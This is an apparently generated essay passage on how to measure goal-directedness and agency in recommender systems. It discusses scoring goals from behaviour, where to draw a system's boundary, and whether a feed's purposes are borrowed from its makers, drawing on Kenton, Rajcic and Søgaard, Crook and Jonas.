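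Experiments can settle some of these questions. Suppose that half of a recommender's requests come from phones, where it picks the longer-watched video 80 per cent of the time, and half from laptops, where it picks at random. Overall it picks the longer-watched video 65 per cent of the time, so the goal of watch time in general scores 0.05. The goal of watch time on phones scores higher, at 0.10, because it predicts the phone choices well and makes no prediction about laptops, which makes it the better predictor overall. With records from phones alone, both goals would have scored 0.19.

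MacDermott and colleagues saw a similar effect on their simulated grid. When they enlarged the goal from one square to four, a perfect player's goal-directedness score for that goal fell, because doing well at an easy task is weaker evidence of trying. But when they used software to search for the best-fitting goal, the score stayed high. The player always went to the nearest goal squares, so a goal made up of only those squares predicted its route better.

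This process has no natural end. The finest description is that a feed has the goal of showing exactly the posts it shows, and any deterministic feed would get the maximum score for that goal. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by scoring only outcomes outside the system's own actions, and mention that an analyst could instead penalise complicated goals. Both rules are sensible, but the analyst has to choose them.

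Rajcic and Søgaard are therefore right that no experiment will single out one correct wording of a goal, but this matters less in practice than it may seem. To find out whether a feed makes people lose sleep, an investigator has to distinguish watch time in general from watch time before midnight, because the two goals lead to different recommendations at 2 a.m. The investigator can ignore the difference between watch time and watch time on every day except 29 February.

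### Other agents and the choice of model

Another objection is about agents that influence each other. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that the usual causal diagrams leave out this mutual influence, and that methods which include it soon require too much computation. Their example has two mice and one piece of cheese. If one mouse sees the other move away from the cheese, it has to decide whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the answer depends on what the other mouse believes about the first.

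Recommenders operate among other agents, such as video makers, who study what a feed promotes and change what they produce. If a feed shows more and more long videos, it may be pursuing watch time, or makers may have stopped producing short ones because they believe the feed ranks them low. Within a single session, an analyst can treat makers' behaviour as fixed, because the software ranks videos in less than a second and makers take days or weeks to respond. Over months that assumption is much weaker, and a score would describe the recommender only as it behaved alongside those makers and users.

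The score also depends on how the analyst describes the system's decision. Suppose a feed chooses from 1,700 posts, half on cooking and half on football. It always picks the topic that the user watches longer, then picks a post from that topic at random. If the analyst describes the decision as a choice between two topics, the feed scores 0.69 out of a possible 0.69. If the analyst describes it as a choice among 1,700 posts, the feed still scores 0.69, but the maximum is 7.44, so it gets only about 9 per cent of the available score.

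Looking inside the software, as Xu and Rivera (2024) do in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, gives some evidence about how a model learned, but it would not reveal whether a feed pursues minutes of use or revenue. They trained copies of a language model on mathematics problems. Some copies got feedback on every fragment of text in an answer, and others on only one random fragment, which the researchers take as a rough counterpart of the distant rewards that call for planning. A second program learned to distinguish the two groups by their internal activity, and still could when the copies had trained on different problems.

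Rajcic and Søgaard tried to identify the goal itself. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to determine from a network's raw weights alone which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. But many different sets of weights can produce the same behaviour, so the networks' internal activity, which Xu and Rivera used, might have been more informative.

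Abel and colleagues argue more generally that any judgement about whether a system is an agent depends on the observer's choice of frame, which specifies the system's boundary, what counts as the source of its actions, which goals are meaningful and which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than of the system.

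That objection goes too far, because two analysts who agree on the options, the outcomes and the boundary should get the same score from the same data. Speed is also relative, yet anyone can check that a passenger's speed is zero relative to the train and 100 miles per hour relative to the track. Still, "this feed is goal-directed" is incomplete until somebody states the frame. Abel and colleagues go further and call the choice of frame arbitrary, although they also raise the possibility of choosing frames by how well they predict or explain. Rajcic and Søgaard are willing to keep such measures as practical tools if people who use them state their assumptions.

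### Where the system ends

Whether a recommender counts as an agent depends most on where we draw the system's boundary. Kenton and colleagues test whether a system would adapt its policy if its actions had different effects, and they apply this test to a thermostat. If somebody rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will operate as before, so it is not an agent by itself. But designers who knew about the new wiring would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent. Likewise, a policy that has finished training usually fails the test by itself, but the policy and its training process together pass it.

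We can divide a recommender in the same way. Suppose a fault makes the app stop every long video halfway through, and advertisers later decide to pay for purchases instead of minutes watched.

| Change | Ranking model alone | Model with its retraining | Company with its staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user starts skipping cooking videos | Shows fewer of them, because its inputs have changed | Shows fewer of them | Leaves this to the software |
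| Long videos stop halfway | Keeps recommending them | Learns that they bring fewer minutes and recommends shorter ones | Repairs the fault |
| Advertisers pay for purchases instead of minutes | No change | No change, because the weights still reward minutes | Changes the weights |
| Goal that best fits these responses | None, by Kenton and colleagues' test | Minutes watched | Revenue |

The middle boundary needs some defence, because retraining by itself aims at accurate predictions. Kenton and colleagues analyse a common reinforcement learning design with the same structure, in which a "critic" forecasts the reward from each action and an "actor" takes the action with the best forecast. The critic's goal is accuracy and the actor's is to follow the critic's forecasts, so neither aims at reward directly, but the two together do. An analyst who treated the critic as the only agent would conclude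 that the system was not trying to influence the reward, which Kenton and colleagues say is wrong. In a recommender, the predictive model corresponds to the critic and the sorting by score to the actor. Together they can pursue whatever the weights reward, although gaps in the platform's records can limit this, as they apparently did before the sleep-reminder campaign.

Counting the company as part of the system makes a goal easier to find, but it also makes the finding less informative about the software. Staff can replace almost any part of a recommender, and many companies set numerical targets for it. By the same reasoning, a roulette wheel is part of an agent, since a casino would order a different wheel if the rules of the game changed, but this is no reason to describe the wheel itself as purposeful.

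Cristianini, Scantamburlo and Ladyman (2021) draw the boundary wider still in *The social turn of artificial intelligence*. They describe many online platforms as "social machines", in which software and large numbers of human participants operate as a single system, and argue that under certain conditions such a system is an autonomous agent with a goal. This boundary may suit questions about how a platform as a whole behaves, but it is a poor choice for studying preference shifts, because it treats a change in users' tastes as a change inside the system instead of an effect the system has on users.

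Kenton and colleagues advise analysts to choose variables that they care about and know how to measure and change, and give a recommender's selections and a user's preferences as good examples. Analysts can use a similar rule to choose the boundary of the system. An engineer who wants to know what a feed will do overnight, when no staff are working, should study the model and its retraining. A regulator considering a ban on a ranking rule should also include the staff, because they would write the replacement.

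### Borrowed purposes

Burr and colleagues classify recommenders as agents that pursue their own goals autonomously, in the sense that the program itself makes the decisions. It has a model of its users, acts on that model and learns from the results. It may benefit a user, but only as a means to its own goal. For example, a news site's software offers an article that the user will value because this brings a click.

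Yet Burr and colleagues also write that the designer selects the program's goal and keeps it fixed, and that this goal reflects the goals of whoever developed the program. It therefore seems odd to call the goal the program's "own". The label is compatible with their account of the designer's role if "own" means only that the goal differs from the user's and that the program pursues it.

Crook avoids a single verdict. His full profile of a watch-time recommender looks roughly like this:

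| Rating | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| High | Goal-directedness; coordination between its parts |
| Moderate to high | Flexibility; learning |
| Low to moderate | Autonomy; coordination of its actions over time |
| Very low | Reflection on its own goals; having a body |

Crook stresses that the ratings are rough estimates. His main point is that the profile is uneven, which matters because he thinks people recognise agents mostly by signs such as a body and movement with no apparent outside cause. A feed has neither, so users may not be wary of it even though it is good at getting results. Crook admits that the evidence for this last step is only suggestive.

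A recommender's low reflection matters more to the question of goals than its low autonomy, because no part of the system can evaluate whether watch time is still worth pursuing. YouTube's staff had to question the old metric themselves.

Critics of the cybernetic tradition conclude that such machines have no purposes except those of their makers and users. Taylor made a version of this argument in 1950, and Nahas traces a fuller version through the philosophers Hans Jonas, Georges Canguilhem and Gilbert Simondon. Purpose is extrinsic when it comes from outside, as a knife's does, and intrinsic when it comes from the thing itself. Jonas distinguished serving a purpose, as a thermostat does, from carrying one out. He argued that when a pilot steers a ship using instruments, the purpose belongs to the pilot and not to the whole system of pilot, ship and instruments. If the pilot is only following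 orders, the purpose is the commander's. Canguilhem regarded machines as extensions of human organs, and thought that people began to forget this once machines carried their own energy supply.

Jonas holds that the chain of orders has to end in a living thing, because an organism must keep acting to stay alive. By this standard, a recommender's purposes clearly come from people, since it does nothing to keep itself running. If it loses money, the staff will switch it off, and the ranking model won't resist.

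Crook notes, however, that the objective engineers write down may differ from what they intended. Suppose the makers of a feed want satisfied viewers but reward it for clicks. Given two videos, it picks the one with more clicks 95 per cent of the time and the more satisfying one 55 per cent of the time. The feed scores 0.49 for clicks and 0.005 for satisfaction. Predicting its choices from its makers' purpose would work hardly better than chance. If the only purpose involved is the one borrowed from the makers, it is hard to explain why the feed so reliably achieves something else.

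The critics have a good answer to part of this. Promoting misleading thumbnails was a failure only because people wanted something better than clicks. The software met its objective and had no standard of its own by which it had failed. By contrast, a patient whose hand shakes while lifting a glass fails by their own standard, because they want the water. So we can use the objective to predict what a feed will show next, but we need its makers' purposes to explain why it has malfunctioned.

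Simondon added that organisms create new goals as well as keeping to existing ones. The AI agents at YouTube that rewrite a recommender's reward come closer to this than a thermostat does, but they choose among the new rewards using business metrics the company gave them.
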